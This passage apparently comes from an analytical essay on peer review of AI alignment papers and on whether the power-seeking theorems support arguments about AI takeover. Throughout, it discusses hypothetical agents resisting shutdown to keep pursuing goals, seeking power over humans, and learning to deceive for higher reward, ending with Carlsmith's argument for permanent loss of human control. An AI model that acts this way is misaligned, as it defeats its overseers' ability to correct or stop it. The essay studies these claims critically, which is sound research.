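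| Experiments | Referee 1 wanted real data. Referee 2 asked whether the results came from showing the robot only one demonstration. Referee 3 thought the improvement was significant. |
| Value of the framework | Referee 1 called the work novel. Referee 2 liked its generality and the insight it gives. Referee 3 thought its main value depends on how realistic and important the model is. |
| Danger from machines | No comments. |

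The most serious objection is to Theorem 1, which turns the two-player game into a problem for a single coordinator. To return to the two-player game, the proof relies on the claim that the robot can simulate the coordinator. Referee 4 thought this contradicted the definitions, because the coordinator's instructions include a rule for the human.

But the robot can work out the human's rule without being able to apply it. The robot and the coordinator have seen the same states and actions, so the robot can calculate the whole instruction, carry out its own part and leave the rest to the human. It also needs to know her rule to learn about θ from her action. If she makes two staples exactly when θ is below 0.446, the robot can infer from seeing two staples that θ is below 0.446. The step is therefore sound, and the proof was probably unclear. Referee 2 had noticed that the paper and its supplement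 described the coordinator's problem differently, which probably added to the confusion.

Referee 4 gave no reason for rejecting the proof of Theorem 3. If the numbering did not change before publication, Theorem 3 is the claim that in some games the human does better by not demonstrating like an expert. One example is enough to prove this, and the office-supplies example is valid.

Referee 2 came closest to an objection that critics of the framework later made. This referee suggested, as a question of interpretation, treating the starting probabilities simply as the robot's prior belief. The referee did not mention that the robot may then have ruled out the human's real θ, as it did for the woman who wanted staples and got paperclips. None of the four referees questioned the assumption that a person knows her own θ, which a follow-up project set out to remove the next summer.

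Referee 4's doubt about the assumption that demonstrators are experts is odd, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shared it. Their teaching theorem is an argument against relying on that assumption.

The paper opens with King Midas and Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose. Only Referee 3 commented on this, asking for a longer explanation of the Midas analogy because some readers might not know the story. No referee disputed that a machine with the wrong purpose would be dangerous or asked whether a robot that plays the game would be safer. None of the theorems depends on either claim, so a referee could review the paper properly without considering them.

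Referee 3 also complained that the first motivating example came on page 6 and wanted one much earlier. The published introduction describes a person teaching a robot to make coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues may have added this in response, or it may already have been there and the referee was counting only worked examples.

NIPS accepted the paper but did not publish the scores or the reasons for its decision. The reviews suggest that the proofs were not what the referees liked most, because none praised the theory, two found it slight and one thought that part of it might be wrong. The referees praised the model, the insight that teaching differs from expert performance, and the size of the improvement in the simulation. The theorems may still have helped by meeting an expectation that the paper include some theory. No referee complained that theory was missing, as one might have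 if the paper had offered only a definition and a simulated grid.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a related paper, had a similar reception. It proposes one formal model for many kinds of human feedback, such as demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, in which an area chair explains the recommendation, the referees first questioned whether the framework changed anyone's understanding or was closer to a literature review with a theory attached. After the reply and discussion, they decided it was novel and useful because it helps researchers compare existing algorithms. The meta-review does not mention proofs.

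### The power-seeking papers and the off-switch game

Reviews of the power-seeking theorems would be more informative, since these theorems are much closer to a claim about dangerous machines. NeurIPS handled the reviews of the 2021 and 2022 papers on OpenReview, a website separate from its proceedings. Those two records were not accessible, so it is unknown here whether the referees objected to the proofs, the model, its relevance to real agents or the safety claim. IJCAI does not normally publish reviews, so those of the off-switch game are probably not public. The detailed evidence about what referees checked therefore comes from the CIRL paper, the earliest of the four.

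The published abstracts at least show the original claims of the two power-seeking papers. In 2021 Turner and colleagues presented their theory as a way to clarify a dispute between researchers who expect AI systems to seek power and those who don't. In the abstract they claim only that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power in certain environments, and they don't say that anybody is in danger. NeurIPS listed the paper under theory and under reinforcement learning and planning.

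Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 abstract states an alignment worry outright. It begins with the "enormous risks" that would follow if capable agents generally have an incentive to seek power, and ends by suggesting that "retargetable training procedures may train real-world agents which seek power over humans". That last claim goes beyond the theorem, which concerns how many parameter settings lead to which outcomes. NeurIPS published the paper anyway, so by 2022 a main-track paper could state such a worry outright if a theorem came with it. It is unknown whether any referee asked for the claim to be supported or weakened.

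Turner told Filan in a September 2021 podcast interview that the 2021 paper should not by itself significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk, because it deals with optimal policies and with agents that can observe everything. When Filan asked whether the work had changed anyone's mind, Turner recalled perhaps a handful of significant shifts and no complete reversals. Some alignment researchers who already believed that agents tend to seek power had pushed back, growing suspicious of the model when the theorems turned out to have exceptions.

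This is a reasonable reaction from people who trust a conclusion more than a new formalism, but it limits how much they can learn from a theorem. If they accept the model when its results match their views and doubt it when they don't, the proof cannot make them more or less confident in the conclusion.

Turner also gave Filan three reasons for the research. He wanted to find where the argument for danger could fail, so that somebody could build systems to which it does not apply. The work had also made him less confused about earlier arguments. And he thought there was "some persuasion value" in papers that get into "more normal conferences". So he expected acceptance to affect what outsiders believed, though he did not say he had chosen theorems to get papers accepted.

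### The same subject, studied with people

A paper on this subject did not need theorems to get into NIPS. In the same year as the CIRL paper, the conference accepted *Showing versus doing* (2016), which has none, and published all six reviews of it. Like the CIRL paper, *Showing versus doing* asks how a person should behave when a robot or another person is learning from her. It proposes a model in which a teacher picks the path that best distinguishes the true goal from the alternatives, and it tests the model on human participants.

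In the first experiment, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach their goal, while others had to show somebody else which goal it was. Those who were showing chose paths that made their goal easier to recognize. In the second experiment, coloured tiles could be either safe or costly. People who only wanted to finish generally took the shortest good route. People who were showing took longer routes and stepped on more kinds of safe tiles, so an observer could see which colours were harmless. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not account for teaching, inferred the rewards better from the paths of people who were showing than from those of people who only wanted to finish.

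This is the kind of evidence that Referee 1 found missing from the CIRL paper, where the teacher was a simulation that knew the robot's algorithm. The participants in *Showing versus doing* did not need to know the algorithm to teach it something. The grids were very small, so the experiments don't show that people would teach equally well in a kitchen or an office.

One referee read the paper's main algorithm line by line and found that its loop could never run, because the code sets a quantity to infinity and then continues only while that quantity is small. The same referee noticed that one result, 0.82 for showing and 0.87 for doing, went the opposite way from what the text said. Another thought the statistical tests were inappropriate and asked whether people's behaviour had merely become more random when they were showing, which would also fit the data. A referee calculated from the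 tables that the overall difference between the two conditions was only about 0.02.

Some referees wanted more mathematics. One complained that the predictions appeared "only verbally, not mathematically" and asked whether they could be derived from the model. But another, who admitted they lacked the training to judge the model's importance, was delighted by the experiments with people, in a field "littered with advancements based solely on mathematical acrobatics".

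Referees asked for human data from the paper with theorems and for derivations from *Showing versus doing*, which had human data. NIPS accepted both, which is good evidence that a paper on teaching robots did not need a theorem in 2016. It is weaker evidence about alignment arguments, because *Showing versus doing* still had a mathematical model and none of its six reviews mentions any claim about dangerous machines.

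### A follow-up that gained theorems

Lawrence Chan's experience is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Chan joined Russell's centre at Berkeley as an intern in 2017 and worked with Hadfield-Menell on the version of CIRL in which the human does not yet know her own preferences. He describes what happened to the resulting paper in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*.

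He wrote the first draft of the formalism in less than a week and called it cooperative reinforcement learning. Solving it was harder. In a CIRL game the robot tracks its belief about the human's reward function, but here it also had to track what the human believed about her own reward function. The usual methods scaled very badly with beliefs about beliefs, so Chan instead trained a neural network with memory, using reinforcement learning on simulated humans.

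He submitted the paper to ICML, which rejected it in April 2018. As he recalls, the referees had three main complaints. The framework was general, but nearly all the experiments covered one narrow setting. They couldn't tell what to conclude from the framework and the toy experiments, or whether any theorems supported a conclusion. Many referees also misread the method and thought he was using reinforcement learning to work out the human's behaviour. He had written much of the paper in the last two or three days before the deadline.

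He then kept only the narrow setting and wrote up some theory, which was much easier with the smaller scope. This setting, known as a multi-armed bandit, has several actions, and nobody knows their average payoffs at the start. At each step the human suggests an action, the robot takes that action or a different one, and the human sees the payoff.

Chan's second post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, goes through the resulting propositions. The main one is that a robot can do badly forever if it ignores that the human is still learning what she likes. Suppose apples are worth 0.5 to her on average and durian 0.9, but she has only ever tried apples. She suggests apples because she knows them. A robot that treats the suggestion as her settled preference brings apples every day, so she never tries durian and loses 0.4 a day. If the robot knows she is learning, it will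 sometimes bring durian even though she asked for apples.

Another proposition shows that the human can help more by acting informatively than by choosing what looks best in isolation. The paper called this surprising, but Chan now thinks it was pretty obvious. He says most of the material apart from the main result and the training method was "proof of competency/proof of work", included so that readers would take the main contributions seriously. One further proposition and its corollary, which involve somewhat intricate mathematics, feel the most like this to him. He would now replace the other theorems and many of the experiments with a simple application to real human data.

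HRI, a smaller conference on human-robot interaction, accepted the revised paper in 2019 with reviews that Chan calls decent but not stellar. He has mixed feelings about the change to a bandit setting, which got the paper published but, he writes, "cut away most of what made the original formalism interesting". The idea came from CIRL, but the published version does not mention it, which he thinks was an overreaction to the referees.

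Chan added theorems after ICML rejected his formalism, and HRI accepted the new version. But he also changed the scope and title, had more time to write, and submitted to a different conference with different referees, and any of these could have made the difference. His account is also a recollection from years later and contains at least one slip. In the first post he says ICML rejected the paper, but in the second he refers to referees from ICLR 2018.

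His judgement about why the theorems were there is harder to discount, because he wrote them and calling them proof of work doesn't flatter him. His testimony supports the idea that a young researcher in this field felt pressure to prove things, but it can't show that the proofs persuaded the referees.

### Formal papers at workshops and a prose argument at ICLR

Some formal work on alignment never appeared at a main conference. Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility*, with its adjusted utility functions, at a workshop of the AI conference AAAI in 2015. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* at another AAAI workshop in 2016. It tried to formalize Bostrom's thesis five years before Turner and colleagues published their own formalization. As Turner described the earlier paper to Filan, the agent's utility is a sum over parts of the universe,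 and the agent can move resources between them. Even if it does not care what happens in some region, it has a use for that region's resources elsewhere.

Neither paper can be counted as a rejection, because authors often choose a workshop for its audience, and nothing here indicates that either paper was submitted to a main conference first. The two papers do show that formalizing an alignment argument did not automatically get it into the main track.

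*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and co-authors, is equally hard to classify. It compares assistance games with the more common method of learning a reward function and then maximizing it. NeurIPS (2020) hosted a talk on it that December, but the conference week also includes workshops, so the talk does not imply that the main track accepted the paper. ICLR's 2021 decision on it could not be established, so the paper adds nothing to either side of the comparison.

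*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), published at ICLR, is the clearest example of an alignment argument accepted without a theorem. It argues in prose, supported by other people's experiments, that future AI systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people to get higher reward, acquire goals that carry over to situations unlike their training, and seek power in pursuit of those goals. The last claim is instrumental convergence, the same thesis that Turner and colleagues needed a symmetry argument to state as a theorem.

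The paper was slow to reach ICLR. Ngo and colleagues posted the first version in August 2022 and the fifth in September 2023. The September preprint's abstract argues that without substantial effort to prevent it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The published abstract instead examines "the technical difficulty of fine-tuning hypothetical AGI systems" to pursue aligned goals. It calls the work a position paper and begins by noting that AI systems have already reached human performance in some narrow domains. The claims about deception and learned goals appear almost word for word in both versions.

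The new opening presents the problem as technical and calls the systems hypothetical, which a sceptical referee would probably prefer. But Ngo and colleagues could have made these changes on their own initiative before submitting. The ICLR reviews, which might have shown whether referees prompted the changes, were not accessible.

The 2016 papers may still have needed their theorems. Ngo and colleagues could cite the behaviour of real language models, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had no comparable systems to cite. The argument had also become familiar to many more people by 2024. Proofs may have substituted for evidence when little evidence was available. The two dates fit this explanation, but they also fit several others, including changes in referees' tastes and in who the referees were.

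### How much a handful of decisions can prove

All these comparisons treat an acceptance or rejection as if it measured something stable about a paper. NIPS tested this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Four papers dropped out without review, and *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* gives the decisions on the other 166.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
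|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 percent, but most of their agreement was on papers to reject. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 accepted only 22 of those. A paper that one committee accepted therefore had about an even chance with the other.

The decisions were still far from random. If each committee had accepted as many papers as it did, but at random, both would have accepted about 11 papers instead of 22, and they would have disagreed on about 64 instead of 43. Committee 2 accepted 51 percent of the papers that Committee 1 accepted and 18 percent of those that Committee 1 rejected. So an acceptance is some evidence that a paper has what referees want, but one committee's verdict also depends a lot on luck.

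This experiment took place two years before NIPS reviewed the CIRL paper, so it is the closest available measure of how reliable that decision was. NeurIPS repeated it in 2021, the year of the first power-seeking paper, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that they wanted to know whether growth had made the decisions less consistent. The full analysis, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), found that it hadn't. The two committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers, and about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran the process again.

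According to a summary by CSPaper, one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other chose as spotlights. The summary also reports that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This is a reason for caution about the decisions of the new position-paper track, where NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of 496 papers.

If the CIRL paper and the two power-seeking papers each had an even chance with a second committee, all three would have been accepted again only one time in eight. The odds were better if they were stronger than the average accepted paper, as they may well have been. Chan's paper might also have fared differently. In 2014, about one in six papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other. Chan finished the paper in a hurry, so its chances may have been lower, but a second committee at ICML could conceivably have accepted it without a theorem.

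The sample is also skewed toward accepted papers. It includes eight acceptances (the four alignment papers, *Showing versus doing*, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Chan's revised paper, and the paper by Ngo and colleagues) and one rejection, and most of the cases are here because they were accepted. Alignment papers that were rejected and then abandoned are hard to find, with or without theorems, so the eight-to-one ratio doesn't show how likely either kind is to be accepted.

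A proper test would take all the alignment submissions to one conference and compare the acceptance rates of those with and without theorems. If a theorem doubled a paper's chances from 25 to 50 percent, which would be a very large effect, a researcher would need about 58 papers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more papers. The researcher would also have to allow for the possibility that people who can prove theorems write better papers in other respects.

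ICLR would be the natural place to study this, since it publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected submissions. Such a study would still miss anything authors removed before submitting. For example, Hadfield-Menell recalls that his motive for CIRL would not have got through peer review in 2015, but the paper's referees never saw that argument.

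## How the power-seeking claim changed from draft to draft

Hadfield-Menell's recollection is the only evidence of what he left out of the 2016 paper, but the drafts of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* are public. Turner and colleagues posted ten versions between December 2019 and January 2023 on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before and after review. Over those three years, they extended the theorems to more cases and claimed less about real AI systems.

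| Draft | What the authors claimed | Rewards and environments covered |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2019 | "We prove", in the abstract; also a theorem that farsighted agents usually acquire resources | Rewards with the same distribution in every state; finite environments without chance |
| A draft from 2020 | Most reward functions lead to power-seeking, and a theorem suggests that this applies to real agents | Independent rewards with the same distribution |
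| A later draft, close to the sixth version | Sufficient conditions under which optimal policies tend to seek power | The same rewards; chance allowed |
| Mid-2021 | For most prior beliefs about the reward function, one should expect optimal policies to seek power in environments with certain symmetries | Any distribution of rewards |
| NeurIPS paper, 2021 | In such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power; learned policies are rarely optimal | Any distribution of rewards |
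| After acceptance | The same theorems, with a warning that optimal policies can differ greatly from learned ones | Any distribution of rewards |

### The early drafts

A later version presented the theorem about resources only as a conjecture. It is unclear whether a referee, a reader or one of the authors found the problem.

A claim like this is hard to prove in general because an MDP has states and actions but nothing labelled as a resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had built resources into their model of instrumental convergence. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post that accompanies the paper, Turner called this a big assumption, since it isn't obvious what counts as a resource or why an agent's goal must depend on it. He preferred to start from power, so that money counts as a resource because it lets its owner do more. The same money would be of little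 use to somebody living alone near Alpha Centauri.

How useful a step is depends on what the agent can already do. In Turner's travel example, somebody who has to get to a random spot on Earth as fast as possible should probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but somebody with a private jet that can fly anywhere has no reason to. This makes a general theorem about acquiring resources difficult, because it would have to hold for both travellers.

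In the conclusion of the 2020 draft, Turner and colleagues went well beyond the mathematics, writing that one of their theorems suggests that "most RL [reinforcement learning] agents acting in the real world" have power-seeking policies that are Blackwell optimal. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Suppose the household robot's off state is worth 0.6, the kitchen 1 and everything else 0. Pressing the button is worth 0.6 per step and waiting is worth γ, so waiting is better whenever γ is above 0.6, which makes it Blackwell optimal. But a real robot "has" this policy only in the sense that its reward function determines which policy is optimal. The sentence in the draft does not address whether training would ever produce that policy.

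They added that they did not expect anyone to build powerful agents with randomly selected goals. They were concerned that most reward functions lead to power-seeking, so designers should have a specific reason to believe that theirs will not. As examples of goals people care about, they mentioned a vaccine for a deadly virus and making coffee. Seeking power seemed to be optimal for such goals, because a deactivated agent can't earn the reward. This restated the argument about Russell's coffee robot in prose, and they left further investigation for later. The theorem dealt only with shuffled goals, so the case for the goals that designers would actually choose still rested on the informal argument.

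Turner and colleagues were more careful in the draft that came close to the sixth version. They made no assumption about when real systems might start to seek power. They also proved that a map of the environment is not always enough to tell which move is more often optimal. In their example, going up and going right are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If high rewards are more common than low ones (the chance of a reward below x is x²), the chance that going up is optimal is

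(10 + 3γ − 3γ²) / 20

This is above 50 percent for every γ between 0 and 1, but never above about 54 percent. The two cases use the same map and differ only in the distribution of rewards.

In the draft's other example with this distribution, 91 percent seems to be a misprint for 51. Turner repeats the 91 percent in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* and writes that "the vast majority of agents" go up. He correctly explains why agents tend to go up, so a reader who trusts the explanation has little reason to check the number and greatly overestimates how many do.

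### From one distribution to all of them

Until mid-2021 the theorems required rewards to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that every state's reward comes from the same distribution and that knowing one state's reward gives no information about another's. Turner explained this requirement in the accompanying post, using an environment shaped like the robot's house. An agent can eat candy now, or wait and choose later between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. If only candy can ever give a reward, eating it is always optimal, and the agent has no tendency to keep its options open. He called such cases "silly situations". He also said that he didn't expect realistic tasks to have independent rewards, and that the theorems were a basic theory to start from.

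With the assumption in place, the theorems gave ordinary probabilities. Turner's example is a position in tic-tac-toe, played against a fixed opponent by an agent that cares a lot about the future and keeps collecting the reward of the final board. One move continues the game and can lead to five final boards, while each of the other moves ends the game. All the final boards are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the continuing move has a 50 percent chance of being optimal and each alternative has a 10 percent chance. Anyone who believes that rewards are drawn this way should expect these probabilities.

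In a note dated 21 July 2021, Turner reported that the theorems no longer needed the assumption. The new version starts with any distribution of rewards and counts the copies produced by shuffling it among the states. If only candy has a reward, more of the shuffled copies favour waiting than favour eating candy, as with the robot's kitchen reward. The theorem now covers the situation that Turner had excluded, but eating candy is still certain to be optimal under the original distribution. The theorem applies to every distribution only as a statement about its shuffled copies, so its conclusion may be false for the distribution somebody has in mind.

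The definition of POWER changed as well. When all states shared one reward distribution, Turner and colleagues subtracted its average from the average optimal value to exclude the current state's reward. Without that assumption there is no single average to subtract, so the published definition subtracts the current state's own reward. The two definitions agree whenever the old assumption holds.

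The authors also changed how they stated the result. In the abstract of the mid-2021 draft, they claimed that environments with the right symmetries make power-seeking the likely result of optimal play under "most prior beliefs" about the agent's goal. The theorem counts shuffled copies of a belief, many of which nobody would hold, such as that a coffee machine's designers want it to value only the state of being unplugged. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean beliefs that sensible people hold. In the published abstract, they claimed that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, which is closer to what the proof shows.

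The assumption about the agent's patience also changed. In the mid-2021 abstract, the result about larger sets of final outcomes applied to agents with a discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1, whereas the published result applies to agents that maximize their average reward. If two routes lead to the kitchen and one passes through a room worth 5, an agent that maximizes its average reward is indifferent between them, while an agent with γ slightly below 1 prefers the route through the room.

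Both changes came between the mid-2021 draft and the published paper. NeurIPS reviewed the paper that year, so a referee could have asked for either change, but the authors could also have made them unprompted.

### A reader with an older draft

Around the time of the broader draft, a reader who had carefully read the version then available questioned Turner about the theorems on an online forum. Turner apologized, since he had been talking about "a drastically broadened version" that he did not post until soon afterwards.

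In the older introduction, Turner and colleagues had stated that taking actions that allow strictly more control over the future is "always robustly instrumental and power-seeking". (They had renamed instrumental convergence "robust instrumentality" in that draft, because Bostrom's thesis does not describe anything converging.) The reader offered a counterexample, an environment in which the agent starts in the state with the most POWER and, for most reward functions, does best to leave at once for a state with less. Turner agreed that the sentence was poorly worded. He replied that he already knew of such cases, that one of the theorems gave the correct outcome, and that the new abstract included the symmetries that the result depends on.

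The abstract had been corrected before this criticism, so Turner could quote the new version in his reply. Earlier readers may have influenced the paper more. In the 2020 draft, Turner and colleagues thanked 14 people for feedback, including Carey, Filan, Krakovna, and Alan Fern, whose 2014 model was a forerunner of CIRL. Other alignment researchers had therefore commented on the paper well before NeurIPS accepted it, but the acknowledgement does not show what, if anything, their feedback changed.

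Rewriting could not fix the reader's main objection. Suppose the household robot's world includes a log of every action it has chosen, and the log keeps running after the robot is switched off. The robot has two actions at every step, even when it is off. Once it is off, its actions affect only the log. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible logs, and 512 of them begin with pressing the button. If every log counts as a different state with its own reward, the best log is as likely to begin with the button as with the hall. POWER is then the same everywhere, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. But adding a log that affects nothing else shouldn't make a robot less inclined to protect itself.

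Turner accepted the calculation. The theorem is still true in this world, but only because its definition of "most" allows an even split, so each of the two moves counts as optimal for most reward functions when compared with the other. He concluded that instrumental convergence doesn't exist for most goals over such logs. He still expected real agents to show the tendency, because people's actual goals are much more structured than a random preference over complete histories.

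The reader replied that the log is a tiny part of the world, and that a security camera's recording could serve the same purpose. Turner thought a camera was different, because a robot that has been blown up can no longer affect what the camera records, whereas the imagined log goes on recording choices "supernaturally". The reader then proposed a robot sealed in a box, which can still choose actions although they have no effect outside. Turner said he did not want to put more time into the exchange and that his points didn't seem to be getting across.

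They never settled the disagreement, but the formal model had narrowed it a great deal. They agreed on what the theorem implies when the log is present, but not on whether a world with a log is a fair model of the real one, or on which goals should count. The reader also asked for a plain-English description of the environments the theorem applies to, because they were hard to work out from the formal definitions. Turner summarized the result by saying that optimal policies tend to take actions that "strictly preserve optionality", but he had to add that this requires a graphical similarity, and that it isn't enough for one action to leave more options open than another.

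### Turner's later notes

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still found the post beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but now considered it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning, and he expected it to harm the research intuitions of readers who had not first absorbed his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

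That essay argues that reward is a training signal that reinforces some behaviour, and that a trained agent does not necessarily pursue it as a goal. The robot that found the kitchen early and never tried the garden illustrates this, since it is not aiming for the garden's higher reward. If trained agents are generally like this, we can infer little about what they will do from a theorem about which policies are optimal for a reward function.

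The note is on the post, and Turner has been less critical of the paper. When he announced the 2022 sequel, he wrote that the first paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target. He thought the disclaimers he had since added made the updated version "at least passable". He was still proud of the paper and thought it was well written within its scope.

Turner added the disclaimers because he had changed his mind about reinforcement learning after the paper was published. He did not attribute them to a referee.

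Turner thought the sequel would be better for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine learning researchers. It discusses learned policies as well as optimal ones, and he believed it "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic agents. He considered its results informative about, for example, systems that choose actions based on how many diamonds or paperclips would result. Even so, he had come to think common worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided, and whenever he imagined posting the sequel, he felt it would "just make it worse". In the 2020 draft of the first paper, Turner and colleagues had written that they did not foresee a negative impact.

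These are one author's opinions, which his co-authors on the first paper may not share. The opinions also depend on his view of how training shapes an agent, which other researchers dispute. Krakovna and Kramar, for instance, still model a trained agent as optimally pursuing a learned goal.

Still, Turner's objection is serious, though it does not invalidate the proofs. He objects to modeling agents as optimal, which the paper had already listed as a gap between its results and real systems.

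### How later texts restate the theorem

Even Turner's own short versions of the theorem drop some of its conditions. In the 2022 abstract, he and Tadepalli wrote that in fully observable environments "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power". They kept the restriction to optimal policies but left out the symmetry condition. The sentence is false for some environments that lack the symmetries, such as the robot's original house, where the button has no countdown.

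The accompanying post has a similar problem. Turner writes there that agents have a convergent reason to avoid shutdown in "any MDP representing a real-world task" that includes a shutdown state. The surrounding paragraphs limit this claim to agents who care a lot about the future and to rewards that are independent and identically distributed, but quoting the sentence alone drops both conditions. He also defines "most agents do X" to mean that X has a relatively large probability of being optimal, so the phrase is a claim about reward functions, although it sounds like a prediction about machines.

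Researchers who built on the theorems or criticized them have been more explicit about the simplifying assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar list theirs, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats such assumptions as a limit on what the results can support. None of these four texts presents the theorems as proof that AI systems will seek power.

However, all four discuss the theorem or its successor at length, and Turner wrote or co-wrote two of them. They are poor evidence about papers that cite the theorem in a single sentence of an introduction, which are the most likely to omit its conditions. Measuring how often this happens would require taking a random sample of the citing papers and counting how many mention optimal policies, the symmetries and the special meaning of "most".

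## Do the power-seeking theorems support the argument they were written for?

The argument behind the power-seeking theorems has several steps, and the theorems bear on only one of them. Thorstad takes a leading version of the argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so. He also holds that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. On his account, some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe.

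The theorems concern the argument's step about seeking power. In 2021 a critic on an online forum asked whether they apply to the environments that matter. Philosophers later asked whether, even where they do apply, the theorems make that step any more likely to be true.

### The one-way street

The critic wrote while the paper was still a preprint, and reported spending more than 40 hours on it and its earlier versions. The main complaint was that the paper didn't simply describe the environments it covered or explain why proving things about them was useful.

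The critic proposed a car on a one-way street as a test case. Suppose the street has five states, and in each of the first four the car can stay or drive on to the next. The fifth is a dead end that represents shutdown. The numbers below are for a very patient car, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Car's position | POWER if it stays | POWER if it drives on | Reward functions that favour driving on |
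|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Driving on always lowers the car's POWER, because the car can never go back. Yet in the first three positions most reward functions favour driving on, since the best state probably lies ahead. The critic asked which of the theorem's conditions the street violated.

Turner replied that the street fits his theorem about final outcomes, because the car ends up in the dead end for only one reward function in five. But for one move to be both optimal for most reward functions and POWER-seeking, there must be a relabelled copy and the outcomes of the two moves must not overlap. On the street they do overlap, because a car that stays can still drive on later. Turner agreed that the paper did not state this principle and that he needed to fix this.

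In the final version of their paper, Turner and colleagues describe a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes. They warn that in other environments, seeking POWER can be a detour for most reward functions. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, but they do not measure how common.

### The vase

The version the critic read also claimed that a robot crossing a room tends to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it leaves fewer options. The critic objected that many reward functions don't depend on the vase. For the rest, swapping "intact" and "broken" turns every function that rewards keeping the vase into one that rewards breaking it, so the two kinds are equally common.

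Turner conceded that he had underspecified the claim. He meant that most agents will not break the vase immediately, though they may eventually. The critic thought the swap refuted this narrower claim too.

A small example shows that it does not. Suppose the robot passes the vase in two steps, can break it at either step, and then stays where it is. A patient robot cares mainly about the final state, and half of all reward functions favour a broken vase at the end. Half of those give more reward for breaking it at the first step, and the other half for waiting until the second. So half of all reward functions lead to a broken vase, as the critic's swap implies, but only a quarter favour breaking it at the first step. The swap turns every reward function in that quarter into one that favours leaving the vase intact at the first step. The reverse does not hold, because the robot can break an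 intact vase later but cannot mend a broken one.

In the final version, Turner and his co-authors claim only that optimal policies tend to avoid "immediately" breaking the vase. The sentence the critic had quoted lacked that word.

### Pac-Man with random ghosts

The 2021 paper also applies its theorem to Pac-Man, who can reach thousands of final outcomes if he avoids the ghost on his left.

The critic changed the game so that at least one ghost moves at random. Death still leads to one particular "game over" screen with certainty, but a player who survives can no longer be sure of reaching any particular final screen, because the ghosts' positions are part of the screen. So none of the surviving player's possible futures is a relabelled copy of certain death, and the theorem does not apply.

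The conclusion can then fail. Suppose going left means dying at once and leads to one final screen for certain. Going right keeps the player alive and offers two routes, each of which ends in one of two screens with equal probability. Give the five screens the values 1, 1, 0.95, 0 and 0. Of the 30 possible arrangements of these values, 16 favour dying at once and 14 favour staying alive. Dying tends to be better when its screen has a high value, because the value of each other route is the average of two screens, usually one good and one bad.

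If the five values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, staying alive is still better about 62 percent of the time. In this case the tendency holds as an ordinary probability, but not as a claim about the shuffled versions of every reward function.

The critic asked for an example with randomness at every step where the main claim applies, and Turner's next reply discussed only the vase. In the final version, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet, and leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

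Turner also agreed that the theorems needed a cleaner explanation of when they apply, and that nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, though he thought that warning had been more useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. But he didn't accept that the environments were unimportant. He wrote that he could almost always use his theorems to reason about a new environment, and that asking why they were useful was like asking why he had bought a hammer he used regularly.

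The critic also pointed out that the theorems address only one of the instrumental values in Bostrom's thesis, self-preservation. The others are keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Turner and his co-authors accurately call power-seeking one instance of the thesis, but most of Bostrom's list has no theorem.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking control

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's argument depends on a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that many intelligent agents would pursue something so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Many people want money or influence, but almost nobody tries to rule the world.

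The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which matters at a later step of the argument, once an agent is already trying to take control. They help answer the objection that people could simply switch the agent off, but they do not show that it would try to take control in the first place.

Turner and colleagues link shutdown to control only through their conjecture about resources, and they leave open whether seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad is right that the argument needs something to fill this gap, though the gap was already apparent in their paper.

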